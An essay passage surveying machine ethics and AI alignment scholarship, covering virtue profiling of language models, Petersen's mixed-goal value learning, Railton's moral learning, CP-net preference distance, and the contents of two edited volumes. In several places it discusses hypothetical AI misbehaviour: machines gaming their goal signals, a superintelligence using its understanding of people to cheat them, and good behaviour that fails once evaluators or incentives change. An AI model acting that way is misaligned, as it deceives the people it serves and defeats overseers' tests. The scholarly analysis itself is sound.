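A machine that behaves well may still lack good character. Aristotle observed that people can perform just acts without being just, for example because the law requires it or from some other motive. This is a serious difficulty for Wallach and Vallor, because they want assurance about systems that might be much cleverer than the people who test them.

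Researchers can now try out ideas about virtue on language models. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, supporters of virtue ethics consider it a robust foundation for alignment that researchers have neglected. The survey describes concrete implementations as still "in their infancy".

Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, devised a way to compare language models on practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. They asked people and models to rank five possible responses to each of seven everyday ethical dilemmas. For each dilemma and virtue, they proposed an order from the response that best expressed the virtue to the one that expressed it least. They kept an order only if at least 95% of more than 100 evaluations confirmed it. A model's score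 for each virtue depends on how closely its rankings match these orders.

The test shows which responses a model ranks highly, but a model that ranks an honest response first might still deceive somebody when it has a task to finish. The score for practical wisdom is particularly hard to interpret because Aristotelians think wisdom matters most in unusual cases where good judges may disagree, and a 95% agreement rule probably removes many of those cases.

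*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) directly connects alignment to character. It accepts that training can change a model's internal representations, but reports direct evidence that good behaviour and learned values do not always occur together. It therefore recommends a higher standard, under which good behaviour must come from a lasting sensitivity to values and continue when evaluators, prompts and incentives change.

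This supports Wallach and Vallor's view that researchers should care about more than whether a machine's choices match what people want. But it makes their condition for safety harder to meet, because testers can try only the prompts and incentives they have thought of, and a superintelligence would eventually face others.

### Petersen's vague goals

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, is much more sympathetic to the alignment researchers. He writes that he came to the literature on superintelligence as a sceptic and left it scared. Like Russell, he wants machines to learn what people value. The first problem he raises is a seemingly good argument that no machine can learn a final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake.

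Petersen argues that a machine can't learn its final goal, because to learn something is to correct it against a standard. If a machine corrects its supposed final goal against a standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. He traces arguments of this type to Aristotle and Hume. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned to value its queen, but only as a means to winning, and it gives up the queen if it can win by doing so. Its designers supplied the final goal of winning.

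Bostrom suggested getting around this by giving a machine the final goal of bringing about whatever a letter in a sealed envelope describes. The goal never changes, but the machine can learn more about what the letter contains, and in the meantime it acts on its best guesses. For example, it might think there is a 70% chance that the letter describes people being comfortable and a 30% chance that it describes them being free. If sedating everybody is worth 10 points in the first case and −50 in the second, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so the machine leaves people alone.

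Petersen accepts this as learning in an important sense, and compares it to how people discover what makes them happy. Someone can start with a vague final goal and gradually make it more specific, as Scrooge did. But Petersen warns that a machine might cheat by persuading itself that the world already satisfies its goal, which is ordinary wishful thinking. It might also revise the goal to suit the world, which he calls "thinkful wishing", as people do when they decide that the grapes they cannot reach are probably sour.

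Petersen wants the machine to decide what to revise by looking for overall coherence among its beliefs and goals. It makes sense for someone who sees a tiny flying elephant after taking a hallucinogen to distrust the sight, but someone who sees one in a secret genetics laboratory might have more reason to change their beliefs about elephants. Similarly, a machine could sometimes act to achieve its goal and sometimes reconsider what the goal means.

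### Blending simple goals

Coherence does not provide the machine's initial values. Petersen proposes giving the machine many simple goals that blend into a complex one. He calls such a machine "miktotelic", from the Greek for "mixed" and "goal".

He illustrates the idea with a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. We can't easily tell whether the frog wanted a fly or just a dark moving spot. If it could also smell, hear and sense heat, and went elsewhere when it kept catching metal, we would have better reason to think it wanted flies. Similarly, a machine that seeks only smiles might cover the world in tiny smiley faces. If it also responds to laughter, contented sighs, ecstatic dancing, brain scans, what people say about their lives and whether anyone is coercing them, it may eventually infer that happiness explains most of these signals, and pursue happiness.

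The result depends heavily on the mixture. Petersen describes a decision by Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory, about whether to leave Columbia University for Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the options on ten objectives. Petersen invents scores for three:

| University | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple total | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
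| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

The choice between Harvard and Columbia depends on how much weight each goal gets. The designer of a superintelligence would face the same problem with far more goals and much worse consequences. Petersen calls this the "recipe problem" and admits that the designer would probably get only one attempt.

Another problem is that a capable machine could fake several signals at once, as in Taylor and colleagues' example of the sandwich. Adding signals makes cheating harder, which would probably help with a weak machine but offers less protection against a superintelligence. Petersen says only that his machine *may* end up pursuing happiness.

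### Does reasoning about goals lead to ethics?

At the conference, Petersen argued that a superintelligence that thought about its goals would tend to become impartial, and so ethical. By 2020 he was more cautious. In a footnote, he calls his published paper on the subject the best comfort he could find in reply to Bostrom, though "pretty cold". He also accepts that an intelligent system could value anything, including paperclips, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies.

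His proposal is compatible with that thesis. Designers could build two superintelligent machines with the same ability to reason coherently but different rewards. One has simple aversions and rewards that match human judgements of right and wrong. The other is rewarded by the sight of paperclips, the feel of wire and the tinkling sound of clips landing on a pile. If both think carefully about what their goals amount to, the first might develop a moral theory, while the second develops a very sophisticated understanding of paperclips without ever needing to ask whether they are worth making.

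In Petersen's chapter, reasoning leads a machine to ethics only when it already has moral material to reason about. A moral rationalist, who thinks intellect alone can direct people to ethical goals, would disagree, but Petersen does not try to prove rationalism. He can also accept the orthogonality thesis and remain hopeful, because the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and designers might still make a good combination more likely.

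Petersen recommends wide reflective equilibrium, a method many philosophers already use, for the machine with moral material. Philosophers start with judgements about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever one they can change with less damage to the whole. A machine with a basic aversion to violence might therefore conclude that some acts of violence are justified. Petersen hopes a superintelligence would do this so well that people would admire the result.

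A coherent set of values can still be terrible. A machine could resolve a conflict between equality and slavery by giving up equality. Whether it does depends on the judgements it starts with and the weight it gives to each, and these come from people. Wallach and Vallor's second premise therefore applies here too. Petersen doesn't deny this, and says choosing the right values remains the hardest of his problems.

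### Moral learning and character

Railton rejects both programming principles into machines and having machines align themselves with the people around them. He argues that children learn ethics from experience, as they learn language, since adults give them little direct instruction and children do not simply adopt adults' values.

For this to work, a child must begin with a few useful tendencies. Curiosity makes her pay attention to unexpected events. Default trust lets her rely on her senses and on other people before she has evidence that they are reliable, and experience then teaches her whom to trust and how much. Default cooperativeness makes her willing to help. Toddlers try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, even without a reward, and share what they gain from working together. Railton suggests giving machines similar tendencies and letting them work with people as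 apprentices or partners. In a crowded holiday parking lot, for example, a self-driving car might learn how much to push forward and how much to give way.

Railton's evidence about adults gives some support to Wallach and Vallor's interest in character. He asked his students about imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. About 75% said not to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. One explanation is that people have a strong emotional reaction to using physical force. In Railton's "Beckon" case, however, nobody touches the victim. The only way to stop the trolley is to wave a man towards oneself so that he steps onto the track, and between 60% and 70% still said not to do it. In "Wave", 70% to 90% approved of waving the five people off the track, even though another man sees the gesture, steps onto the track and dies.

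The students' answers about trust followed the same pattern. Most said they would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning the man, but that waving would not change their trust. Railton therefore thinks the students may be asking what kind of person would do such a thing. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive, and, as Wallach and Vallor would point out, evidence about how people judge does not show which judgements are right. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a related objection to Railton's earlier work, that even if sophisticated learning produces people's moral intuitions, philosophers still need to give reasons for trusting them.

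### Is ethics part of intelligence?

Railton goes further than Petersen in challenging the orthogonality thesis. He suggests that general intelligence and sensitivity to ethics may have a common root, so nobody could easily remove the ethical sensitivity without damaging the intelligence. Human intelligence depends on language, shared knowledge and cooperation, which all require considerable trust. He also cites research that found psychopaths have trouble with attention, impulse control and predicting bad outcomes.

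He acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but argues that they exploit a community others have built, and that a society of manipulators would learn much less. This is plausible for humans, since no individual knows enough to manage alone. But a superintelligence might copy itself and cooperate with the copies. Humans cooperate on an enormous scale and still keep chickens in cages, so the ability to cooperate does not guarantee kindness to outsiders.

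Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". That depends on humans having something to contribute, so the argument from mutual benefit gets weaker if machines eventually do everything better, which is when people would need it most. The tendencies that Railton wants to build in might still protect people, especially if the machine gives others' goals weight for their own sake. But that protection would come from the machine's design, so it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. A machine designed differently could have the same understanding of people and use it to cheat them.

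Symons argues that choosing the training data is a moral decision. Railton could reply that he wants machines to learn from real social life, which is much richer than internet text. Symons anticipates this reply and answers that some real communities are also better places than others to raise a decent adult. He thinks a machine needs morally sensitive teachers who can criticise their own community's norms.

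This objection is correct, but it does not show that moral learning will fail. Parents choose their children's schools and friends without first agreeing on a moral theory, and many of the children turn out well. A machine's designers must make more of these choices, because they also decide how trusting and cooperative it is at the start. Railton says he has no expertise in how artificial moral learning might proceed and leaves those decisions to others.

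## What room did the 2018 safety and security collection give to machine ethics?

The founders of machine ethics, Wallach, Allen, Moor and the Andersons, did not write for *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (Yampolskiy, 2018), which has 28 chapters by 46 authors. Of the three machine ethicists from the NYU conference, only Rossi contributed. Brent Venable, one of her co-authors, had also published on ethical principles for machines and might count as a second machine ethicist.

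The publisher did not set out to bring the two groups together. In its catalogue, it described Yampolskiy's collection, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, as a book on technical research "from the computer science point of view", and competing books as philosophical and meant for general readers. It also advertised the collection as the first edited volume on building safe and secure advanced machine intelligence. That claim was overstated, since CRC Press had already published a collection on the risks of AI, which included one chapter by Yampolskiy and another on the limitations of machine ethics.

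Yampolskiy arranged the first part of the collection by publication date and the second alphabetically by the first author's surname, so readers can't tell from the chapter order whose work he thought belonged together.

### Eleven reprints

The first part, "Concerns of Luminaries", has eleven chapters, and the second, "Responses of Scholars", has seventeen. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wrote one of the seventeen, confirmed that all the chapters in the first part had appeared before and that the rest were new. He called most of the eleven modern classics in *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (2018). The years in the table come from Michaël Trazzi's chapter-by-chapter review on LessWrong, *Book review AI safety and security*.

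| Chapter | Authors | First appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why the Future Doesn't Need Us | Joy | 2000, in *Wired* |
| 2. The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR | Kurzweil | 2005, in his book *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 3. The Basic AI Drives | Omohundro | 2008 |
| 4. The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | 2011 |
| 5. Friendly Artificial Intelligence | Tegmark | 2015 |
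| 6. MDL Intelligence Distillation | Drexler | 2015 |
| 7. The Value Learning Problem | Soares | 2016, at a workshop on ethics for AI |
| 8. Adversarial Examples in the Physical World | Kurakin, Goodfellow, Bengio | 2016 |
| 9. How Might AI Come About? | Brin | 2016 |
| 10. The MADCOM Future | Chessen | 2017 |
| 11. Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development | Bostrom | 2017 |

A reprinted chapter is not evidence that its author had new contact with the book's other contributors. The chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, is reprinted from the 2014 Cambridge handbook, although Trazzi gives it an earlier date. Soares, who worked at MIRI, had taken his paper to an ethics workshop at a large AI conference. Rossi spoke about moral preferences in a different workshop at the same conference.

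Some of the reprints come close to machine ethics, though machine ethicists did not write them. According to Trazzi, Kurzweil thought that people could not control a greater intelligence directly, so they should foster good values in society now and expect machines to reflect them. Brin discussed robots that grow up in human homes like children. This approach is bottom-up in Wallach and Allen's sense and resembles the moral learning that Railton recommends.

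### Seventeen new chapters

The new chapters cover a wide range of subjects. They are grouped here by topic:

| Topic | Authors |
|---|---|
| Ethical theory and methods | Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable; Prasad; Umbrello and De Bellis; Walker |
| Goals and behaviour of advanced AI | Häggström; Herd, Read, O'Reilly and Jilk; Jilk; Miller |
| Catastrophe and politics | Sotala; Tinnirello; Torres; Turchin and Denkenberger |
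| Security of existing systems | Kuznetsov and six others; Portugal and three others |
| General essays | Bekdash; Frenkel; Warwick |

Ethical theory also appears in David Jilk's own chapter, on verification. Jilk represents a deontology, a moral theory based on duties, as a formal standard for an agent's behaviour. He shows that no general procedure can establish whether an agent will always meet it. Proofs of such results usually start from Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If someone had a perfect checker of good behaviour, they could take any program, build an agent that runs it and lies if it stops, and use the checker to find out whether the agent will ever lie. The result would show whether the program stops, so the checker can't exist.

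This is a problem for anyone who hopes to specify a machine's duties and then prove that any given machine obeys them. But like Wolfram's argument about irreducible programs, it doesn't prevent engineers from choosing to build only machines simple enough to check.

### Measuring the distance between preferences and ethics

The most technical of the four ethics chapters is by Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Rossi and Venable. They wanted a machine to compare what a person prefers with what ethical principles recommend. They represented both as conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net has a node for each feature of a decision and a table that ranks the feature's possible values, all else being equal. An arrow from one feature to another means that the second feature's ranking depends on the first feature's value. For example, someone might prefer red only if the car is a convertible.

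In an example with two yes-or-no features, a self-driving taxi can take School Street or the main road, and it can drive fast or slowly. Anna is late and wants the shorter route, past the school. Ben prefers the main road because it is smoother. Both like to go fast. The ethical priorities favour the main road over School Street. They also favour driving fast on the main road, where slow cars hold up traffic, and slowly on School Street.

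| CP-net | Diagram | Route | Speed on School Street | Speed on the main road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Route, Speed (no arrow) | School Street | Fast | Fast |
| Ben | Route, Speed (no arrow) | Main road | Fast | Fast |
| Ethical priorities | Route → Speed | Main road | Slow | Fast |

To derive an ordering, start with the best outcome and change one feature at a time for the worse. For the ethical priorities, the best outcome is main road and fast. Slowing down makes this worse, moving to School Street at the same slow speed makes it worse again, and speeding up there is worst of all. The ordering is therefore:

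main/fast > main/slow > School/slow > School/fast

Anna's network puts School/fast first and main/slow last. It does not rank School/slow against main/fast, because each has one feature she likes and one she dislikes. Ben's network puts main/fast first and School/slow last, and does not rank the other two against each other.

In *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018), Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues measured the disagreement between two CP-nets by scoring every pair of outcomes. A pair scores 1 if the two networks rank it in opposite ways and 0 if they agree. If only one network ranks the pair, it scores at least a half but less than 1. They used a half in their experiments.

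| Pair | Anna prefers | Ben prefers | Ethical priorities favour | Anna's count | Ben's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School/fast, School/slow | School/fast | School/fast | School/slow | 1 | 1 |
| School/fast, main/fast | School/fast | main/fast | main/fast | 1 | 0 |
| School/fast, main/slow | School/fast | Unranked | main/slow | 1 | ½ |
| School/slow, main/fast | Unranked | main/fast | main/fast | ½ | 0 |
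| School/slow, main/slow | School/slow | main/slow | main/slow | 1 | 0 |
| main/fast, main/slow | main/fast | main/fast | main/fast | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 4½ | 1½ |

Dividing by six, the number of pairs that at least one network ranks, gives a distance of 0.75 for Anna and 0.25 for Ben. The same team's *Preferences and ethical principles in decision making* describes a procedure that compares this distance with a threshold set by the designer to check whether preferences are "close enough" to the principles. With a threshold of 0.3, the taxi would do what Ben wants. Anna's preferences are too far from the principles, so the taxi would have to look for a compromise, such as the main road at high speed.

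The example also shows a weakness of the method, because the distance counts disagreements regardless of how serious they are. If roadworks close the main road, the taxi has only School Street left, and under Ben's preferences, which have already passed the test, it would drive fast past the school. Ben's preferences would fail the test at a threshold of 0.2, but a low threshold would also mean overruling people whose disagreements are harmless.

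Rossi had suggested a stricter rule in slides on MIRI's website. The moral order takes priority, and preferences decide only when they are consistent with it. Under this rule, Ben's taxi would slow down. However, preferences could decide only between outcomes that the moral order doesn't rank. In the example it ranks all four, so the passengers' wishes would never matter.

Counting pairs soon becomes slow. Nine yes-or-no features produce 512 outcomes and 130,816 pairs. Loreggia and colleagues therefore devised a shortcut that looks only at the tables. It requires an order of features that suits both networks, with no feature depending on a later one. If there are *m* features, a difference in one row of a feature's table counts

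2^(*f* + *m* − 1 − *p*)

where *f* is the number of later features and *p* is the number of features that the ranking depends on in either network. In the taxi example, a difference about the route counts 2² = 4, and a difference in either speed row counts 2⁰ = 1, so the maximum is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Anna differs from the ethical priorities on the route and on the speed past the school, and scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Ben differs only on the speed past the school and scores 1/6, or about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.2, the exact distance would stop Ben and the shortcut would let him through.

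The shortcut also gives speeding past a school a quarter of the weight it gives choosing the wrong street. Speed gets less weight because it comes later in the order, regardless of how dangerous it is.

In tests with nine features, the exact method took about 33 seconds to compare two networks and the shortcut took 27 milliseconds. When the researchers asked which of two networks was closer to a third, the shortcut gave the wrong answer about 9% of the time. A second version, which needs no shared order of features, was wrong about 13% of the time. The researchers generated the networks at random because they had no suitable real data, so the results are more informative about speed and accuracy than about ethics.

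Someone also has to supply the ethical network, possibly by drawing on people's own judgements. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2025), by Awad, Levine, Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and colleagues, describes a related model that was better than standard machine learning at predicting when people would accept cutting in line. But Wallach and Vallor's objection to learning values from observation applies here too.

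*Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, a chapter by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues in Liao's ethics book, deals with the same problem and also recommends CP-nets for checking whether preferences are compatible with ethical priorities. Their chapter in Yampolskiy's safety book is called "Value Alignment via Tractable Preference Distance", but the title in Liao's book doesn't mention alignment, and the chapter is in the part on building ethics into machines. The same work could evidently be presented as either AI safety or machine ethics.

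Rossi had ways to reach AI risk researchers besides Yampolskiy's book, since MIRI's website has slides by her. The Future of Life Institute's website also has slides by Rossi (2017), which name Loreggia as a postdoctoral researcher on her project. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, one of the project's papers, Greene, Rossi and colleagues expected people and machines to make many decisions together.

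### Voting on a machine's values

In his chapter, Mahendra Prasad argues that value alignment needs social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a group decision, because humans do not share one set of values. Russell's machine has the same problem when two people want incompatible things.

Majority voting does not always solve it. Suppose three people rank the values that a powerful AI should put first:

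- Ada: privacy, safety, freedom
- Bo: safety, freedom, privacy
- Cy: freedom, privacy, safety

Ada and Cy prefer privacy to safety, Ada and Bo prefer safety to freedom, and Bo and Cy prefer freedom to privacy. Whatever the AI puts first, two of the three would prefer something else. This is Condorcet's paradox. Kenneth Arrow later proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Prasad favours approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable and the one with the most marks wins. Because it doesn't use rankings, Arrow's theorem does not apply to it directly.

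Prasad also uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, and with 101 people the figure is about 98%. If each person has only a 40% chance, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This helps explain why Prasad, following Condorcet, wants institutions that produce as many honest, altruistic, knowledgeable and independent voters as possible. But the theorem assumes that there is a right answer, so someone who thinks there are no moral facts could accept the arithmetic and still deny that it applies to values.

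Before the first vote, designers must also decide whose values count and how to measure them, especially for people who are dead or do not exist yet. Prasad raises both questions, and Trazzi mentions them. Prasad proposes a four-stage procedure, adapted from Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls, for drawing up a constitution for a superintelligent AI. He cares most that voting systems are reliable for important decisions, and suggests adding an element of chance so that voters gain less by misrepresenting their preferences.

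In the simplest version, the organisers draw one ballot at random and follow it, so nobody has a reason to lie about their first choice. But if one voter in a hundred is a fanatic, there is a 1% chance that the fanatic chooses the AI's values, which fits badly with Prasad's wish for reliability on important decisions. A practical scheme would have to restrict what a random ballot could decide.

Prasad was early in applying social choice to AI alignment. Six years later, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) still found little work connecting computational social choice with the alignment of modern AI systems.

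### Designing with stakeholders

Steven Umbrello and Angelo De Bellis recommend value sensitive design, an existing method in computing. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, describes three kinds of investigation that designers repeat throughout a project. In conceptual investigations, they identify who will be affected and which values are at stake. In empirical ones, they study how people use the technology, and in technical ones, they examine how its construction helps or hinders those values.

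In *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents* (2018), Umbrello and De Bellis gave the example of a robot that cares for an elderly person. The designers might first make it ask permission before every small task, out of respect for the person's autonomy, and then find that the constant questions annoy people and interfere with its help. They would then study how people use the robot, reconsider what respect requires, and change the design.

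Umbrello and De Bellis argued that this is better than waiting for an accident and then looking for someone to blame. They also warned against giving the machine its designers' own morals, and wanted to start instead from values that different cultures share but express differently. They admitted that philosophers dispute whether such values exist.

The care robot suits value sensitive design because its mistakes are small and easy to correct, unlike the ones that most concern AI risk researchers. Umbrello and De Bellis called their results preliminary and said nobody had yet adapted the method precisely for intelligent agents. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argued that AI requires some changes to the method, partly because people may not understand how a machine has learned something.

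### Consequences or duties

The philosopher Mark Walker argues that safety is a reason for people to prefer consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, over deontology. In Trazzi's account, a utilitarian values happiness and tries to maximise it, while a Kantian values good will and must never subtract from it, for instance by treating a person solely as a means. Walker adds two theories, "ukantianism" and "kutilitarianism", which presumably swap these parts, so that one requires maximising good will and the other forbids subtracting from happiness.

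If so, the swap is useful for thinking about trolley problems. Both maximising theories could allow a machine to sacrifice one person to save five, and the other two could forbid it. Whether the sacrifice is allowed would depend less on the values in a theory than on whether the theory requires maximising.

Walker's preference is defensible, since a machine that may never break a rule might have to let a catastrophe happen. But several chapters in the same book explain why a powerful maximiser is dangerous, and Taylor and colleagues' example of people on opiates is roughly what could happen if a machine maximised the wrong idea of happiness. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) accepted that duties look like an attractive target for alignment because they are popular, fairly easy to implement and forbid many harms, but he argued that the link between moral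 alignment and safe behaviour is weaker than many have hoped. If he is right, choosing the correct moral theory would not make a machine safe.

### Whom the ethics chapters cite

The preprint of Umbrello and De Bellis's chapter lists 54 works, not counting four duplicates. By a fairly strict count, ten are about machine ethics and eleven are AI risk research, so Umbrello and De Bellis drew on both fields almost equally. The ten include a 1997 paper by Allen, but not *Moral machines* or anything by Moor or the Andersons. Umbrello and De Bellis also discuss work by Bringsjord, another machine ethicist, that is not on the list.

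Many of these references are brief. Umbrello and De Bellis cite Allen's paper alongside two others for the point that what is good for an artificial agent may not be good for a human. They cite most of the MIRI papers in similar groups. They draw much more on the philosopher Keith Abney, who had written on robot ethics. He distinguished the ethics of a robot's makers, the principles they put into it, and the ethics it might one day work out for itself.

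Neither author had published much in either field, so none of these references counts as a cross-citation between the two groups. Umbrello was connected to AI risk research, though, through his work for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. In the preprint, he and De Bellis thank Phil Torres, another contributor to the collection, for feedback. Umbrello and the collection's editor later wrote *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* (Umbrello and Yampolskiy), which applies value-sensitive design to autonomous vehicles.

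Without the same count for the other ethics chapters, we can't say how much machine ethics their authors had read. Rossi is a machine ethicist, and she and her colleagues cite Wallach and Allen, as well as the Andersons, in related papers. Trazzi reports that Bostrom and Yudkowsky respond to Kurzweil and cite Omohundro in their reprinted chapter, and was pleased that later chapters in the first part build on earlier ones.

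Some of the AI risk contributors discussed their drafts in person. Häggström wrote that James Miller, Kaj Sotala and Torres presented theirs at a research programme on existential risk that he helped organise in Gothenburg in autumn 2017. He does not mention anyone who wrote one of the four ethics chapters taking part.

### What reviewers made of it

Trazzi went through the whole book and was unimpressed by all four ethics chapters. He found the one on preference distance hard to follow without a background in CP-nets, and the one on value-sensitive design too abstract. He thought Prasad had adapted an article on AI ethics without addressing safety in particular, and that Walker had covered ethics only superficially and had not addressed safety. Trazzi was reading to learn about AI safety, so these authors did not persuade at least one reader on the safety side that their work was relevant.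 He made similar complaints about some chapters that had nothing to do with moral theory, including Edward Frenkel's personal essay.

The publisher's page for Yampolskiy's collection quotes two independent reviews. J. Beidler, a retired professor at the University of Scranton, called it a thoughtful discussion of the state of the art that would best suit specialists. A reviewer in the journal *International Affairs* found the chapters well integrated and recommended them to computer scientists, security experts and hackers. The reviewer listed the book's three themes as security, artificial intelligence and safety, and did not include ethics. The praise for integration is surprising, because the publisher told readers they could read the chapters in any order or skip some.

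Two of the endorsements on the same page come from people close to the book. Jacek Zurada, who praised the editing, disclosed that he was Yampolskiy's colleague at the University of Louisville. Häggström called the book indispensable. On his blog, he admitted that he had a vested interest and that the chapters were uneven in quality.

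## What room did the Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI give to AI risk?

*The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), edited by Dubber, Pasquale and Das, is the longest of the three books at 881 pages. Its contents page lists 44 chapters by 59 authors, none of whom had published mainly on AI risk. The index lists only three pages under existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, and they come at the end of a chapter on economics.

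### A handbook "in context"

Dubber, a professor of law and criminology, directed the Centre for Ethics at the University of Toronto, which launched a workshop series called Ethics of AI in Context in 2017. The *Editors' Preface* (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2020) dates the idea for the book to late that year, under the working title *Handbook of Ethics of AI in Context*. The editors had dropped "in Context" by the time they invited contributors in summer 2018. An earlier version of the preface, posted by the centre's journal (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2019), dates a workshop for the book to March 2019. Oxford University Press published the Handbook on 9 July 2020, three months before the Liao volume.

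The editors meant four things by "contextual". They wanted to judge AI by law, regulation and policy as well as ethics, and to treat it together with related technologies such as robotics and Big Data. They recruited from the social sciences, the humanities and the professions as well as computer science. They also invited criticism of everybody involved, from technical experts and venture capitalists to government officials and the general public.

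The editors seem to have chosen contributors mainly to cover many disciplines. Part IV has nine chapters that each give the perspective of a discipline or profession, from computer science to design, and four that each cover a region of the world. Part V has ten chapters on uses of AI, such as transport, medicine and migration. AI risk research fits none of these categories, so the editors had no obvious reason to invite someone to represent it. Machine ethics does not fit them either, but a few machine ethicists contributed as philosophers or computer scientists, and Bostrom or Russell could have done the same.

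In *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI'*, Dubber told Zulak (2020) that he liked Oxford handbooks because they let him "define the canon of the field and also shape it". He also wanted to feature scholars people had not thought of as central.

### The authors

| Part | Chapters | Authors | Machine ethicists | AI risk researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
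| I. Introduction and Overview | 3 | 4 | Powers, Ganascia | None |
| II. Frameworks and Modes | 4 | 7 | None | None |
| III. Concepts and Issues | 14 | 20 | Dignum | None |
| IV. Perspectives and Approaches | 13 | 15 | Kuipers | None |
| V. Cases and Applications | 10 | 13 | None | None |

The philosopher Thomas Powers had asked whether a machine could follow Kant's ethics, and the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had written ethical rules as logic programs. Benjamin Kuipers, also a computer scientist, had written about how robots could earn people's trust. Dignum, who had spoken at the NYU conference, wrote the chapter on responsibility. Jason Millar, who had written about the ethical settings of self-driving cars, might also count as a machine ethicist under a broader definition. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott's chapter on weapons with a "minimally just ethical AI" is about machine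 ethics, but writing it doesn't make them machine ethicists.

Several others had worked on robot ethics, including Joanna Bryson, David Gunkel, Ron Chrisley and Kathleen Richardson. They had mostly discussed how people should use or treat robots, and less often how a robot should make moral choices, so they count as neither machine ethicists nor AI risk researchers.

No author seems to have been on the staff of an AI risk institute at the time. Paula Boddington was at Oxford, like Bostrom, but the title page of her *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* lists her in the computer science department. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, came closest. A later notice, JFI's *Anton Korinek*, describes him as Economics of AI Lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Bostrom's institute.

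Some authors did know the arguments about superintelligence. John Danaher had published on Bostrom's arguments, mostly criticizing them, and Susan Schneider had written about superintelligent minds. But Danaher's chapter is about sexuality, and Schneider's, written with Cody Turner, is about whether a person could merge with AI. Ganascia had written a book in French treating the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, as a myth.

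### What the index shows

The table matches entries in the index of Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2020) to the chapters they refer to.

| Index entry | Pages | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 489–91 | Economics (Korinek) |
| Superintelligence | 71–72, 125, 309, 487–91 | Relationships with machines (Donath); codes and standards (Boddington); merging with AI (Turner and Schneider); economics (Korinek) |
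| Singularity hypothesis | 36–37 | Overview (Powers and Ganascia) |
| Control problem | 309 | Merging with AI (Turner and Schneider) |
| Value alignment | 426 | Computer science (Kuipers) |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 426 | Computer science (Kuipers) |
| Stuart Russell | 30 | Overview (Powers and Ganascia) |
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom) | 560 | Anthropology (Richardson) |
| Jaan Tallinn | 685 | The military (Scholz and Galliott) |
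| Wendell Wallach; Colin Allen | 545–46 | Philosophy (Gunkel) |
| James Moor | 469 | Cognitive science (Chrisley) |

The first six entries cover 12 of the roughly 840 pages of chapters. That count excludes the entry for "technological singularity", which covers all of Turner and Schneider's chapter. The chapter is mainly about brain enhancement and whether a person could survive it.

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Yampolskiy have no entry in the Handbook, but neither do the Andersons, and there is no heading for machine ethics. By this measure, the Handbook gave both fields very little room.

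Some of the names appear for reasons that have little to do with AI risk. Russell appears for the standard AI textbook he co-wrote. Tallinn, who helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is named on page 685 with Noam Chomsky, Demis Hassabis and Skype, the company he co-founded, so the passage is probably about public appeals against autonomous weapons. Bostrom's book is named on the same page as *The Bell Curve*, a notorious book about IQ, in a chapter where Richardson discusses what people mean by intelligence.

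Absence from the index proves even less. Kuipers names Russell in the main text of page 426, but the index entry for Russell omits that page. Kuipers also cites Bostrom in a note, and the indexer seems to have skipped the notes. The entry for "AGI" refers readers to "artificial general intelligence", a heading that does not exist. The index is therefore better evidence of how much space a subject received than of what the authors had read.

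### Superintelligence as an economic problem

Korinek (2020), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases where the price system conflicts with ethics. Many of them involve externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. For example, a company that sells a biased hiring program does not pay for the harm to applicants the program wrongly rejects. Korinek put AI systems that "hack the human brain" or reduce human autonomy in the same category.

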